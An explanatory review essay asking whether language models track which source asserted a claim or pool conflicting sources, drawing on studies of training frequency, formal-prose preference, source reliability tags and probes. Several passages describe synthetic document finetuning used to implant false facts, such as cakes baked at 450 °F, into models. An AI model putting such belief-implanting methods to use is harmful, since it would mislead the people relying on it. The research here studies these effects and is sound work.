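# Do language models track who asserted what, or average conflicting sources into one belief?

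## What would it mean for a model to track sources rather than average them?

Large language models produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. They learn to do this from enormous collections of web pages, books, news and forum threads, whose authors disagree about dates, diets, politics and the quality of films. Conflicting claims can also appear in the model's input during use, when a user contradicts a retrieved web page or two web pages contradict each other. A model might keep track of who made each claim, or it might blend the claims into a single view. Which it does matters to developers who want to train truthful models, and to anyone who wants to find out what a model itself believes, if it believes anything.

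### Training, prompts and probes

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of "New Orleans is in", after which a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". In pre-training, the developer feeds the model the start of a passage, then adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Repeated over much of the internet, these adjustments make the model fluent and able to recall many facts, but nothing in the procedure checks whether a passage is true.

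Parametric knowledge is what a model can answer from its weights (also called parameters), without help from the prompt. Most models the public uses go through post-training, in which the developer rewards responses that people or other models rate highly. This turns the raw predictor, or base model, into an assistant with a fairly steady manner.

The prompt is the text the model has to continue, which can include a question, instructions and documents. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They depend on the prompt, while the weights normally stay the same from one conversation to the next.

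Researchers often inspect a model's activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from them, such as whether a sentence is true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to using a brain scan to work out whether somebody thinks a claim is true. But a probe can rely on anything that happens to correlate with the right label in its training examples. Herrmann and Levinstein describe truth probes whose accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France". Even a probe that stays accurate shows only that the information is present in the activations. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to alter the activations and check whether the output changes.

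### A town with two founding dates

Call a source whoever or whatever a claim comes from: an author, a publication, a user, a retrieved document, a character in a story. Suppose that 70% of the training documents about some town come from source A, who dates its founding to 1820, and 30% come from source B, who dates it to 1850. A prompt asks for the year and names no source. An ideal predictor of the training text would answer with a mixture:

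$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})=\sum_{\text{sources}}P(\text{source}\mid\text{question})\times P(\text{answer}\mid\text{source},\text{question})$$

To get the probability of an answer, we multiply the probability that each source is speaking by the probability that it would give that answer, then add the results. For 1820 this comes to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for 1850. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write this sum as an integral over hidden author states, which include a speaker's emotions and goals as well as beliefs.

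The training penalty pushes a model towards these numbers. For each token, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For the founding year, a model that splits its probability 70/30 has an average penalty of about 0.88 bits. A model that puts 99% on 1820 has an average penalty of about 2 bits, because its penalty on the documents with the other date is so large. As Kang and colleagues point out, minimising this penalty is equivalent to minimising the divergence between the model's distribution and that of the corpus, so with enough data and training a base model should approach the corpus frequencies.

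If the prompt changes to "According to B, the town's founding year was", we can distinguish three outcomes. In *pooling*, the model gives each answer a probability based on its overall support in the data, whichever source the prompt names. In *settling*, the model gives the same answer every time. In *source tracking*, the answer changes with the named source and matches what that source said.

| Outcome | No source in the prompt | "According to A" | "According to B" |
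|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 70% 1820, 30% 1850 | 70% 1820, 30% 1850 | 70% 1820, 30% 1850 |
| Settling on one claim | 1820 | 1820 | 1820 |
| Source tracking | 70% 1820, 30% 1850 | 1820 | 1850 |

Pooling and tracking predict the same answers when the prompt names no source, so a 70/30 split on the bare question can't show which one the model is doing. The table also separates settling from tracking a little too neatly. A historian who thinks A is right will answer 1820 to the bare question and still report B's date correctly. Likewise, a model could settle on one date when the prompt doesn't ask about sources and track who said what when it does.

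Tracking can show up even when the prompt doesn't name B. Suppose nine in ten of B's documents use metric units and one in ten of A's do. If the prompt is a passage in metric units, the probability that B wrote it rises from 0.3 to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. A model that tracks sources should then give 1850 about a 79% chance, while a model that pools them would stay at 30%.

Pooling averages the sources' probability distributions, not the dates themselves. The mean of 1820 and 1850, weighted 70/30, is 1829, but the pooled distribution gives 1829 no probability because neither source does. If the model writes the year digit by digit, it starts with "18", then writes 2 with probability 0.7 or 5 with probability 0.3, and ends with 0. Getting a mean out of a model takes an extra step, since the usual way of generating text isn't designed to produce a mean or a median. *Regression-aware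 Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik et al., 2024) shows that the mean of the model's distribution is the best answer if the score is squared error, and the median if it is absolute error.

Greedy decoding, for instance, approximates the single most likely answer, which is the right policy when only an exact match counts. In the town example, the model prints 1820 every time, even though it gives 1820 a probability of 70% and 1850 the other 30%. Pooling with greedy decoding therefore looks just like settling. To tell them apart, one has to read the probabilities directly or sample the answer many times. A test that names B is safer in this respect, because a model that tracks sources will print 1850 even under greedy decoding.

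Real models depart from the ideal mixture. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced frequencies would put 50% on the correct version. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters put 59% on the correct version. Frequency matching is best treated as a baseline, and deviations from it need explaining.

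After post-training, as Kang and colleagues describe it, the speaker's personality hardly depends on the context any more, since developers want one consistent voice. The researchers compared base models with their post-trained versions on human conversations. The base models predicted human text about as well as their own output, while the post-trained models predicted their own output very well and human text much less well. The 70/30 prediction therefore applies to base models, and an assistant might well answer "1820" flatly.

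### Why prediction rewards working out the author

A pooling model's 0.88-bit loss on the town's founding year is avoidable. If something earlier in the document shows whether A or B is writing, a model that uses this clue can predict the year with near certainty, which reduces the loss to almost zero. Jacob Andreas based an account of language models on this incentive to identify the writer.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) starts with an imaginary encyclopedia written by three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors accept one set of propositions, B-type authors accept a different set, and O-type authors accept everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and no byline. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles of ten propositions each and trained a small LSTM on them (an older design than the transformers behind current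 models). Of the new articles he sampled from the trained network, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author, close to the proportions in the training set.

If the two sets were equally large and had no propositions in common, a model that pooled them and drew each proposition independently would stick to A's set for a whole article only about once in a thousand tries. The network must therefore have carried information about the author from one proposition to the next. A linear classifier on its internal state at the fifth token identified the author type with 98% accuracy, even though the training data contained no author labels. When Andreas started the network from the average state of A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

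Andreas thinks the web resembles this encyclopedia. He describes an "incoherent internet" in which most documents are internally consistent but the whole is contradictory. One of his examples is a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". The claim is false and surely rare in the training data, but to continue the sentence plausibly, a model has to predict what else an author who believes it would believe. He also cites an experiment by Radford and colleagues (2017), who trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network came to predict whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit at a high or low value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote.

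Later work has generalised the point from authors to personas, meaning speakers with characteristic beliefs and style. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona by the traits that persist across one speaker's documents. It notes that inferring these traits can make the speaker's text easier to predict, which motivates the hypothesis that pre-training teaches models to simulate the personas in their data.

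The incentive to track sources extends beyond the toy result, but it can be weak. It exists only where the context holds some clue to the author, and tracking a source that accounts for a handful of documents barely reduces the total loss over a training run. A single-author encyclopedia article is also an easier case than web text, where one writer may quote another in order to disagree. Andreas says that real models do not infer authors' states so cleanly. His account gives a reason to look for source tracking, but whether a given model does it for a given pair of sources has to be tested by experiment.

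### Three places for a conflict

In the town example, both dates come from the training data, but conflicts can also involve the prompt. Researchers mostly classify conflicts using the scheme in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024). An *intra-memory* conflict is within the model's parametric knowledge, typically because training texts contradict each other. An *inter-context* conflict is between two passages in the same prompt, such as two retrieved web pages with different founding dates. A *context-memory* conflict is between the prompt and the model's weights, as when the model learned 1820 and the user pastes in a document that gives 1850. Xu and colleagues attribute this last kind mainly to outdated training data and to misinformation, some of it deliberate.

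They identify intra-memory conflict by divergent answers to differently phrased questions, but a model that tracks sources perfectly would also diverge if one phrasing resembled A's writing and another B's. Controlled experiments avoid this ambiguity by putting the contradiction in the training data deliberately. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, gave each of 1,000 fictional people two biographies that differed in one fact, such as the person's university, and trained models on both. They then prompted the models for the university without hinting at which biography to follow. In GPT-2 XL, an older open model, uncertainty about the answer fell steadily through the middle layers, as it did in a comparison model that had seen only one biography per person. In about the last eight layers, it rose again as probability moved to competing answers. This is roughly what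 we would expect if the model pooled its sources, although a model that tracks sources would also split probability between the answers when the prompt doesn't indicate a source.

Different kinds of conflict can occur together. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) needed to know what each model had in memory so they could study context-memory conflict. They asked a question, had the model write out its answer with supporting background, then gave it the same text as evidence and asked again. On one set of questions, GPT-4 changed its answer 3.9% of the time and the smaller Vicuna-33B 16.6%. These models are from 2023, but the difficulty is general. A model's memory may already contain competing answers, so a document in the prompt adds to an existing conflict.

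### What "belief" can mean here

The mixture formula has a term for who is speaking and a term for what that speaker would write, but none for the town's real founding date. A model could get both terms exactly right without representing which date is correct. Andreas concludes in a footnote that when a corpus comes from people with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about any proposition. The beliefs belong to the individual authors whom the model simulates in context.

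That does not settle whether a model has beliefs of its own, and philosophers dispute whether the word applies at all. Shanahan (*Talking About Large Language Models*, 2022) argues that a simple question-answering system built on a language model does not, properly speaking, have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that a system can track truth as a means to some other goal, much as humans do even though evolution selected them for reproduction. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) raises a separate worry that internal states may not count as beliefs if they fail to guide behaviour stably from one prompt to the next.

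The reply about means and goals is somewhat persuasive in the town's case. A and B presumably agree about most towns, so a record of the real dates would help predict what both of them say. But a record of what most people say would help nearly as much, and on well-known facts the two records are very hard to tell apart. This is why Herrmann and Levinstein require more than accuracy before they call an internal representation belief-like. It must also be coherent, giving a sentence and its negation opposite verdicts, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model writes.

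Post-training introduces another possible holder of beliefs, the assistant that users talk to. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe this assistant as a character that the underlying model simulates. They think attributing beliefs to the character is sensible but attributing them to the model is fraught, and they are unsure how complete this account is.

For experiments, it is enough to say that a model believes a claim to the extent that it asserts the claim, reasons from it, defends it when challenged, and encodes it as it encodes known truths. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) test for roughly these things in *Believe It or Not*. One false fact they implanted is that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the true figure is 350 °F. They used synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on machine-written documents that all presuppose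 the claim. They then had the model write code for a smart oven, had a second model argue against the claim over four turns of debate, and used probes to check whether the activations resembled those for true statements.

For comparison, Slocum and colleagues also tried to persuade models of false facts through the prompt alone. The models readily used these facts in their reasoning but often abandoned them in debate, and their activations differed between these claims and genuine knowledge. By the working definition, these models went along with a source without believing it. A single model can also meet some of the criteria and fail others. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model applied that law when solving physics problems but identified it as false when asked to critique a text that asserted it.

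## When training documents contradict each other, which claim does the model learn?

The mixture formula predicts that a model's answers to a bare question will match the frequencies in its training documents, as with the 70/30 split over the town's founding date. Experiments roughly support this, but they also find some systematic deviations, which one popular measurement method exaggerates.

### How often a claim appears

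Checking the prediction on a real model requires counting claims in its training data, which is hard because one claim can be worded in many ways. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, instead counted the documents that contain both the subject and the object of a fact, such as "Canada" and "Ottawa". They did this for each fact in a standard test, using the Pile, a public training corpus of 800 gigabytes. They then gave unfinished sentences like "The capital of Canada is" to four open models trained on the Pile, the largest of which was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters.

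The models did better on a fact when more of the documents about its subject also contained the right answer. When GPT-J failed, it often chose a word that appears with the subject more often than the right answer does. For the owner of Bell Labs, it answered Google, which appears with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents, instead of Nokia, which appears with it in 1,744. Such cases made up 38% of its failures overall, and 95% of its failures on the facts whose subject and right answer appear together least often. The 95% is partly to be expected, because when the right answer hardly ever appears with the subject, almost any wrong answer will have a higher count. Larger models scored better, but their accuracy still depended on the counts. The same was true of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though the counts for those two came from the Pile, which is only a proxy for their real training data.

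These counts can include documents that mention Bell Labs and Google without saying anything about ownership, so they are not counts of contradictory claims. The effect is cruder than pooling, because two words that often appear together can produce an answer that no source asserted. Zhang, Li and Wu, in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, report the same tendency in finetuning (further training of an existing model) and blame it for models' trouble learning new facts from a few documents.

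Krestnikov's small mathematical models give a more direct test because their training texts contradict each other. In some of the corpora, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c. When correct and wrong solutions were equally common, a model with 3.5 million parameters gave the wrong solution a higher probability than the correct one in 53% of test pairs. This rose to 72% when 60% of the training solutions were wrong, and to 90% when 80% were. These percentages count test pairs, and a model that reproduced the training frequencies exactly would favour the wrong solution in every pair even at 60%, so this model followed frequency only roughly.

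Frequency also affects how firmly a model keeps to what it has learned. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. In some runs, a few people appeared very often and most appeared rarely, as in natural text. In those runs, the model was more confident in facts about people who appeared more often.

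Each training document described its people twice, and the researchers also planted contradictions by replacing a small fraction of the details in the earlier description with random values. Without these contradictions, the model followed the prompt over its own memory even when it could recall the fact with high confidence. A contradiction rate of 1% was enough to shift the model towards its learned facts about the most common 5% of people, but for the rarest 5% it still followed the prompt. The model had learned a general lesson about how reliable text is, and nothing in the set-up tied that lesson to a particular source.

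### When two claims appear equally often

A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data should give two equally common claims equal probability. Pham and colleagues trained four models on pairs of conflicting biographies and found an almost exactly even split. The average probabilities of the two competing facts were 0.43 and 0.41 in GPT-2 XL, 0.40 and 0.40 in Llama-3.2-1B, 0.34 and 0.35 in OPT-2.7B, and 0.37 and 0.37 in Qwen3-4B. Comparison models that had seen only one biography per person gave the claim in that biography a probability between 0.60 and 0.66.

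The models usually kept both claims about a person, since each claim was among the model's two most probable answers in roughly 75% to 90% of the tests. The equal averages over 1,000 people could not show this on their own, because a model that settled on one biography per person at random would produce the same averages. Pham and colleagues also tried five wordings of each prompt. For 49% of the people in GPT-2 XL, and about two thirds in the other models, each claim ranked first under at least one wording. Such a model can seem inconsistent under greedy decoding because the two claims are almost equally probable, so rewording the prompt changes which one it outputs.

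The two claims also seem to remain separate inside the model. Pham and colleagues identified the attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) that most promoted each claim. Amplifying the heads behind one claim switched the model's answer to that claim in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers suggest that different circuits retrieve the two claims and that the stronger signal determines the output. If that is right, the claims are blended only late, in the output probabilities, and the model still holds the separate claims needed for source tracking. But the biographies gave the model no reason to connect a claim with a source. In the paper's example, the two versions differ only in the university and the subject studied.

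A model may not split evenly between two claims that appear equally often in training if one arrives later. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) trained a model on altered versions of facts. When the model had not known the original fact beforehand, it gave the altered answer 55.6% of the time, the correct answer 7.1% of the time, and neither 37.2% of the time. Later text doesn't simply replace what was there, but it is hard to conclude more from these figures.

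### Formal prose beats informal prose

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, gave each claim the same number of documents but varied the documents' style. They invented 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. To compare newspapers with novels, they gave each person two sets of details that disagreed on all five points, and presented one set in five newspaper-style biographies and the other in five novel-style biographies. In one newspaper-style text, Olivia Hamilton "embarked on a scholarly path at Stanford University", while a novel-style text about her begins "Once upon a time". They used GPT-4 to help write 50 templates for each style.

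The researchers finetuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from 2023, on this mixture for five passes. They then took short, plain statements such as "Olivia Hamilton worked for" followed by an employer, and compared the probability of the newspaper's version with that of the novel's. Their preference score is the share of comparisons that style A wins:

$$Pr(A,B)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[p(s_A^{i})>p(s_B^{i})\right]$$

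Here $s_A^{i}$ and $s_B^{i}$ are the two versions of statement $i$, and the bracket equals 1 if the first is more probable and 0 otherwise. A model that ignored style would score about 50%.

| Styles compared | Average score for the first, % | Birth date only, % | Employer only, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper vs novel | 63.9 | 80.1 | 55.0 |
| Scientific report vs novel | 61.8 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| Newspaper vs social media | 60.7 | 77.6 | 52.5 |
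| Good vs poor spelling | 59.5 | 74.5 | 54.0 |
| Scientific report vs social media | 59.1 | 76.0 | 54.3 |
| Newspaper vs scientific report | 50.3 | 48.3 | 50.3 |
| Social media vs novel | 50.2 | 52.9 | 45.8 |

When a formal document contradicts an informal one, the model more often learns the formal document's claim. Neither claim has an advantage when both styles are formal or both are informal. Much of the effect comes from birth dates. For employers, the difference is usually a few points, and for majors, the well-spelled version did slightly worse than the alternative, at 48.1%.

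Other models showed the same pattern. In the Pythia family, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size, reaching 77.3% at 6.9 billion parameters. Two Chinese models scored 57.2% and 60.1% on translated biographies. When ten styles conflicted at once, LLaMA-2-7B most often favoured the more formal ones, including textbooks, newspapers, scientific reports and Wikipedia.

In one check that bears directly on source tracking, Li and colleagues rewrote the test statements in the style of a novel, so that a person "was born under the bright sky of" some city. If the model had linked each set of claims to the kind of writer who made them, this style should have shifted its answers towards the novels' claims, much as metric units pointed to source B in the town example. Instead, the model favoured the newspaper version 64.8% of the time, compared with 63.9% for plain statements.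 The stylistic hint was only a few words long, and a stronger one might have worked, but this result suggests that the model weighted claims by their style and then answered without regard to who seemed to be speaking.

The preference for formal biographies may arise simply because they are easier to learn from, since novelistic ones surround each fact with ornament. In a separate experiment without conflicts, the model did learn facts faster from newspapers and scientific reports, and reached higher accuracy. Li and colleagues instead think the preference arises because formal texts agree with the rest of the training data more often, and models learn this during pre-training and give such texts more weight. To test this, they needed sources whose reliability they could control.

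### Newspapers that did not exist

The experiment used two groups of invented newspaper names, A and B, and split 1,000 people into an evidence set and a test set. Each person had contradictory biographies, one beginning with "According to" and a newspaper from group A, the other with "According to" and a newspaper from group B. People in the evidence set also had biographies with no newspaper name, each of which agreed with one side or the other. In the most lopsided condition, nine of these neutral biographies agreed with A for every one that agreed with B. People in the test set had no neutral biographies. After training on everything together, LLaMA-2-7B had to choose between A's and B's claims about the people in the test set.

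When the neutral biographies supported the two groups equally, the preference score was close to 50%. As more of them supported A, the model increasingly favoured A's claims, even about people whom no neutral biography mentioned. At a ratio of nine to one, this preference grew over training and levelled off at around the tenth pass. It also appeared when all the biographies came from a single invented paper, "Global News", and the two groups differed only in whether the volume number was below or above 1,000. The model therefore didn't depend on memorising particular names.

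The same method could undo the preference for formal prose. After training with neutral biographies that supported newspapers and novels equally, the score for newspapers over novels fell to about 50%, and when the novels had nine times as much support, the preference reversed. This result counts against the idea that novelistic biographies are just harder to learn from, since the biographies of the test people were still novelistic. It fits Li and colleagues' account well, but shows only that agreement can create such a preference during finetuning. They lacked the computing resources to test whether the original preference arose this way in pre-training.

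When the newspaper's name came at the start of each biography, the model's internal representations of names from the same group moved closer together, but when it came at the end, groups A and B stayed mixed. This makes sense because the model predicts text from left to right, so a name at the end can't help it predict the biography before it.

The test statements did not mention a newspaper. What the experiment shows is therefore a weighted form of pooling, in which a document from a trusted source counts for more. For two sources, we might write

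$$P(\text{A's claim})=\frac{w_A n_A}{w_A n_A+w_B n_B}$$

where $n$ is the number of documents from each source and $w$ is the weight of each document. In the town example, suppose that each of B's documents counts three times as much as one of A's. The 70/30 split then becomes 0.7 to 0.9, and the minority date wins with 56% of the probability. The weights here are invented, since a preference score doesn't reveal them. A model could use such weights without being able to say which source it trusts, or even what each source claimed.

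### Why scattered errors lose

Truth may have an advantage independent of style or trust, because people who get a sum right all write the same answer, while wrong answers may vary. Krestnikov tested whether this agreement alone would favour correct answers. The main corpus paired correct and wrong solutions to 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. In one version the wrong solutions contained random slips, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11, where the right result is 2x + 15. In another they followed a consistent false rule.

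Researchers usually measure a model's preference in such experiments by checking whether the correct solution is more probable than one wrong solution. Krestnikov shows that this test is biased. Suppose a mistake can take nine forms, and a model has learned only that half the solutions are correct. It can't predict which mistake a wrong solution will contain, so it spreads the remaining probability evenly over all nine. The correct solution gets 0.5 and each wrong one gets 0.5 / 9, or about 0.056. The correct solution then wins every comparison, even though the wrong solutions together are just as probable.

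The remedy is to list every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced and add up their probabilities:

$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{wrong}_i)}$$

A copier of frequencies now scores exactly 50%, however many forms the mistakes can take. The two measures give very different pictures of the same models:

| Parameters | Random errors, pairwise wins, % | Random errors, summed share, % | One false rule, summed share, % |
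|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 48.8 |

The 59.0% at 86 million parameters is nine points more than frequency alone would give. A second corpus, in which each problem came with either a correct or a wrong solution, gave 59.4% at the same size. The pairwise test makes the excess look about four times as large as it is. It also shows a strong preference in the smaller models, where the summed share shows none. The smaller models' very low shares probably don't mean that they favour mistakes. In a related test, a model with 3.5 million parameters trained only on correct solutions still put about a third of its probability on wrong ones, because it was bad at arithmetic.

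When the false solutions followed one consistent rule, models of every size showed no preference for the correct solution. They gave it the higher probability in 43.5% to 48.8% of comparisons, slightly below half because the false solutions were a little shorter and shorter strings tend to be more probable. When both solutions were the same length, the range was 46.7% to 49.3%. The result held in newer-style models with up to 3.08 billion parameters, where the correct solution was more probable in 49.3% to 50.7% of comparisons against a consistent rule and 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors. It also held for Wikipedia text. When Krestnikov consistently replaced names in half of the training paragraphs, turning every "France" into "Japan", the true version of an unseen paragraph was more probable in only 46% to 49% of comparisons.

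Krestnikov proposes in the paper's title that training favours whatever is easiest to compress, and a true rule takes less space to store than a long list of unrelated mistakes. Krestnikov withdraws the main evidence for this in the latest version. Pairwise accuracy had risen from 47% to 79% when wrong solutions followed two false rules at random instead of one, which seemed to show that training penalises more complicated falsehoods. But accuracy rose because the probability of a wrong answer was split between two answers. The summed share, which adds those probabilities together, barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%.

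Predictability seems to matter more. In another experiment the wrong answers varied, but one visible digit in the problem determined which one appeared. The larger models could learn this pattern, and the correct share fell to between 43% and 45%. Even so, the correct answer stayed more probable than the wrong answer the pattern selected, and Krestnikov could not tell whether the models had moved towards the false system or had just become less sure of the right answer. The finding about consistent rules also has an exception. When a false rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a calculation, the correct share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters, and nobody has yet measured why.

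Even without the nine-point advantage, pooling would still often lead to true answers. Suppose that 20% of documents answer a question correctly and the other 80% divide evenly among nine mistakes. Each mistake gets a probability of about 0.09, compared with 0.2 for the correct answer, so a greedy model outputs the correct answer. If the same 80% all repeat one mistake, the model outputs that mistake. A model that only pools answers can therefore seem to know better than most of its sources, except on questions where people share a misconception.

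### Does the same error affect the preference for formal prose?

Li and colleagues also used the pairwise measure that Krestnikov criticises, but the problem does not affect their main results, because each style gave exactly one version of each detail. The five newspaper-style biographies of a person used different words but named the same employer, and the five novel-style ones all named another. A model that only copied frequencies would therefore give each version the same probability and score 50% on average. The results match this baseline, with newspapers scoring 50.3% against scientific reports and the invented newspapers scoring near 50% when their support was equal. In the newspaper-name experiment, the extra neutral biographies were about other people, so they did not change the counts for the claims being tested.

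A pairwise score does not measure the size of the preference. A score of 63.9% means that the model gave the newspaper's claim the higher probability in 63.9% of comparisons, perhaps by tiny margins, not that it gave the claim 63.9% of the probability. If the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities follows a bell curve across comparisons, a score of 63.9% corresponds to an average advantage of only about 0.36 standard deviations. The preference is real, but a modest difference in frequency might outweigh it in most cases. Li and colleagues' experiments with style did not vary style and frequency against each other.

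### From small experiments to pre-training

Most of this evidence comes from small models trained from scratch or from finetuning on invented biographies. Pre-training could give different results because a real claim appears in thousands of documents, mixed with quotations, denials and related facts that support one side. Pham and colleagues saw a sign of this when they repeated their intervention on facts about real people and events. Amplifying the attention heads behind one claim switched the answer in 48% to 78% of cases, compared with 84% to 99% for invented people. They attribute the gap partly to uncontrolled mentions of both answers in the original training data.

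Model size probably matters too. The preference for formal prose grew with model size, and on Krestnikov's main corpus the advantage over random errors appeared only in the largest of the four models. Today's leading models are far larger, so they may depart further from plain frequency. Nothing in the results suggests that size alone would help against a consistent falsehood, where the split remained even in models of up to 3 billion parameters. But a large model has also learned more information that could contradict a false claim, and the corpora with one false rule contained little of that.

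Studies of naturally occurring conflicts are harder to interpret. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) collects real facts that have changed over time or that people dispute, assuming that the training data will contain several versions of them. Pham and colleagues cite it as showing that models are less certain about disputed facts than about settled ones, as pooling would predict. But *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that whether a fact was changeable or disputed was the strongest and most consistent sign that a model would resist persuasion by the prompt, ahead of how popular the fact was. A split between two claims doesn't explain that resistance, since one might expect a document in the prompt to sway a divided model easily. Kim and colleagues' finding that models defer to the prompt where their confidence is low doesn't explain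 it either.

The experiments support the view that models pool conflicting claims when a question names no source, with weights that depend on style and on a source's record of agreement. They provide much less evidence about whether models track who asserted what, because the researchers did not name a source and ask for its claim. Li and colleagues put newspaper names in the training documents but not in the test statements, and Krestnikov's solutions had no authors.

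## Does a model learn which sources to trust, and can it name them later?

In the invented-newspaper experiment, the model learned which newspapers were reliable at the same time as it learned their claims. That leaves open whether a source's record changes how a model learns from that source afterwards. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by letting the model discover which source was reliable and only then giving it new claims. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and they call it implicit because it came from ordinary training rather than a procedure designed to produce it.

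### Two tags and 4,000 people

The researchers took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of their names with aliases made of random characters. A definition such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" meant that xyz was Cleopatra, and "qwerty" was a random tag that stood for the source. Separate documents contained questions about the aliases, such as what xyz did, along with the answers ("queen"). Each person had six questions, about gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality.

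In the first stage, the researchers finetuned Pythia-2.8B, an open 2.8-billion-parameter model from 2023, on definitions and questions together. The answers about an alias were always true of the person named in its definition if the definition carried the reliable tag, and never true of that person if it carried the unreliable tag. For example, a definition with the unreliable tag might identify abc as Socrates while the answers placed abc in the UK. Because the tags were meaningless strings, the model could learn which one to rely on only by comparing definitions with answers in other documents.

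The second stage contained definitions of new people, some with each tag, but no questions. The researchers then asked the model questions about the new aliases, and it answered more of them correctly when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The researchers describe the differences as small but significant, averaged over 20 runs, each with new tags, aliases and groups of people.

Nothing in the second stage rewarded this behaviour. The model learned to predict both kinds of definition about equally well but used one kind more when answering questions, so the difference didn't come simply from memorising that kind better. The first stage had changed how the model would use text it hadn't yet seen.

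A tag could outweigh the evidence about an individual definition. In one variant, the answers contradicted 5% of the definitions with the reliable tag and supported 5% of those with the unreliable tag. The model relied more on the contradicted reliable-tag definitions than on the supported unreliable-tag ones. When the tags didn't predict which definitions the answers would support, the model ignored the tags and relied on the definitions that matched the answers.

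In Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared, more weakly, in a small model trained from scratch on lists of numbers, so it doesn't require earlier training on human text.

The researchers also found a result that is hard to reconcile with the others and that they could not explain. When they asked directly for the name of xyz, the gap between the two tags grew, but definitions with a third tag, which the model had not seen in the first stage, did better than both. When they trained on everything in a single stage, the reliable tag did best. If the two-stage result holds up, the model may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than it learned to credit the reliable one.

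### How a tag could change learning

One possible explanation involves gradients. The gradient for a piece of text is the direction in which training would move the weights to make that text more probable. If the gradient for "xyz is Cleopatra" points roughly the same way as the gradient for "xyz was a queen", training on the definition will also improve the answer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this as an average cosine similarity:

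$$\text{alignment}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\left(\nabla D_i,\nabla Q_{ij}\right)$$

Here $D_i$ is the definition for person $i$, $Q_{ij}$ is question $j$ about that person with its answer, and there are $n$ people with $k$ questions each. The researchers calculated this alignment for the second-stage people while the model was training on first-stage data. It was already higher for definitions with the reliable tag, so the model would generalise further from them.

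It is less clear why training would produce this alignment. Earlier work found that training on small random batches favours weights for which the gradients of different batches agree, and that this tendency weakens as the batches grow. Implicit meta-learning also weakened as the batches grew, and effectively disappeared when each update used the whole dataset. But the model also did worse on everything in those runs, so the test isn't decisive.

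The other explanation is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions with the two tags in slightly different places, and learn in the first stage to retrieve mainly from the place that holds the reliable ones. It would then store new definitions in the same two places. The researchers tested one version of this by training a probe to recover an alias's tag from the activations while the model answered a question about that alias. The probe failed, so the model probably doesn't recall a definition's source and then use it to decide whether to rely on the definition. It might still retrieve mainly from the place that holds reliable definitions without recalling their source.

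The probe succeeded when the researchers put the tag after the alias, as in "xyz qwerty Cleopatra". The model then has to predict the tag from the alias during training, which presumably teaches it to recall the source from the alias. It doesn't have to do this when the tag comes first. The researchers link this to the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". Implicit meta-learning occurred with both orders, so a model can learn more from a reliable source without keeping any detectable record of which source it was.

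### Famous institutions made no difference

Slocum and colleagues tested credibility with more natural documents and found that it had almost no effect on how strongly models trained on them believed false facts. They had Claude rewrite the synthetic documents they had used to implant those facts, such as the 450 °F cake, in three versions. One attributed the content to well-known, credible people and institutions, another used believable fictional ones, and the third removed affiliations and other signs of credibility.

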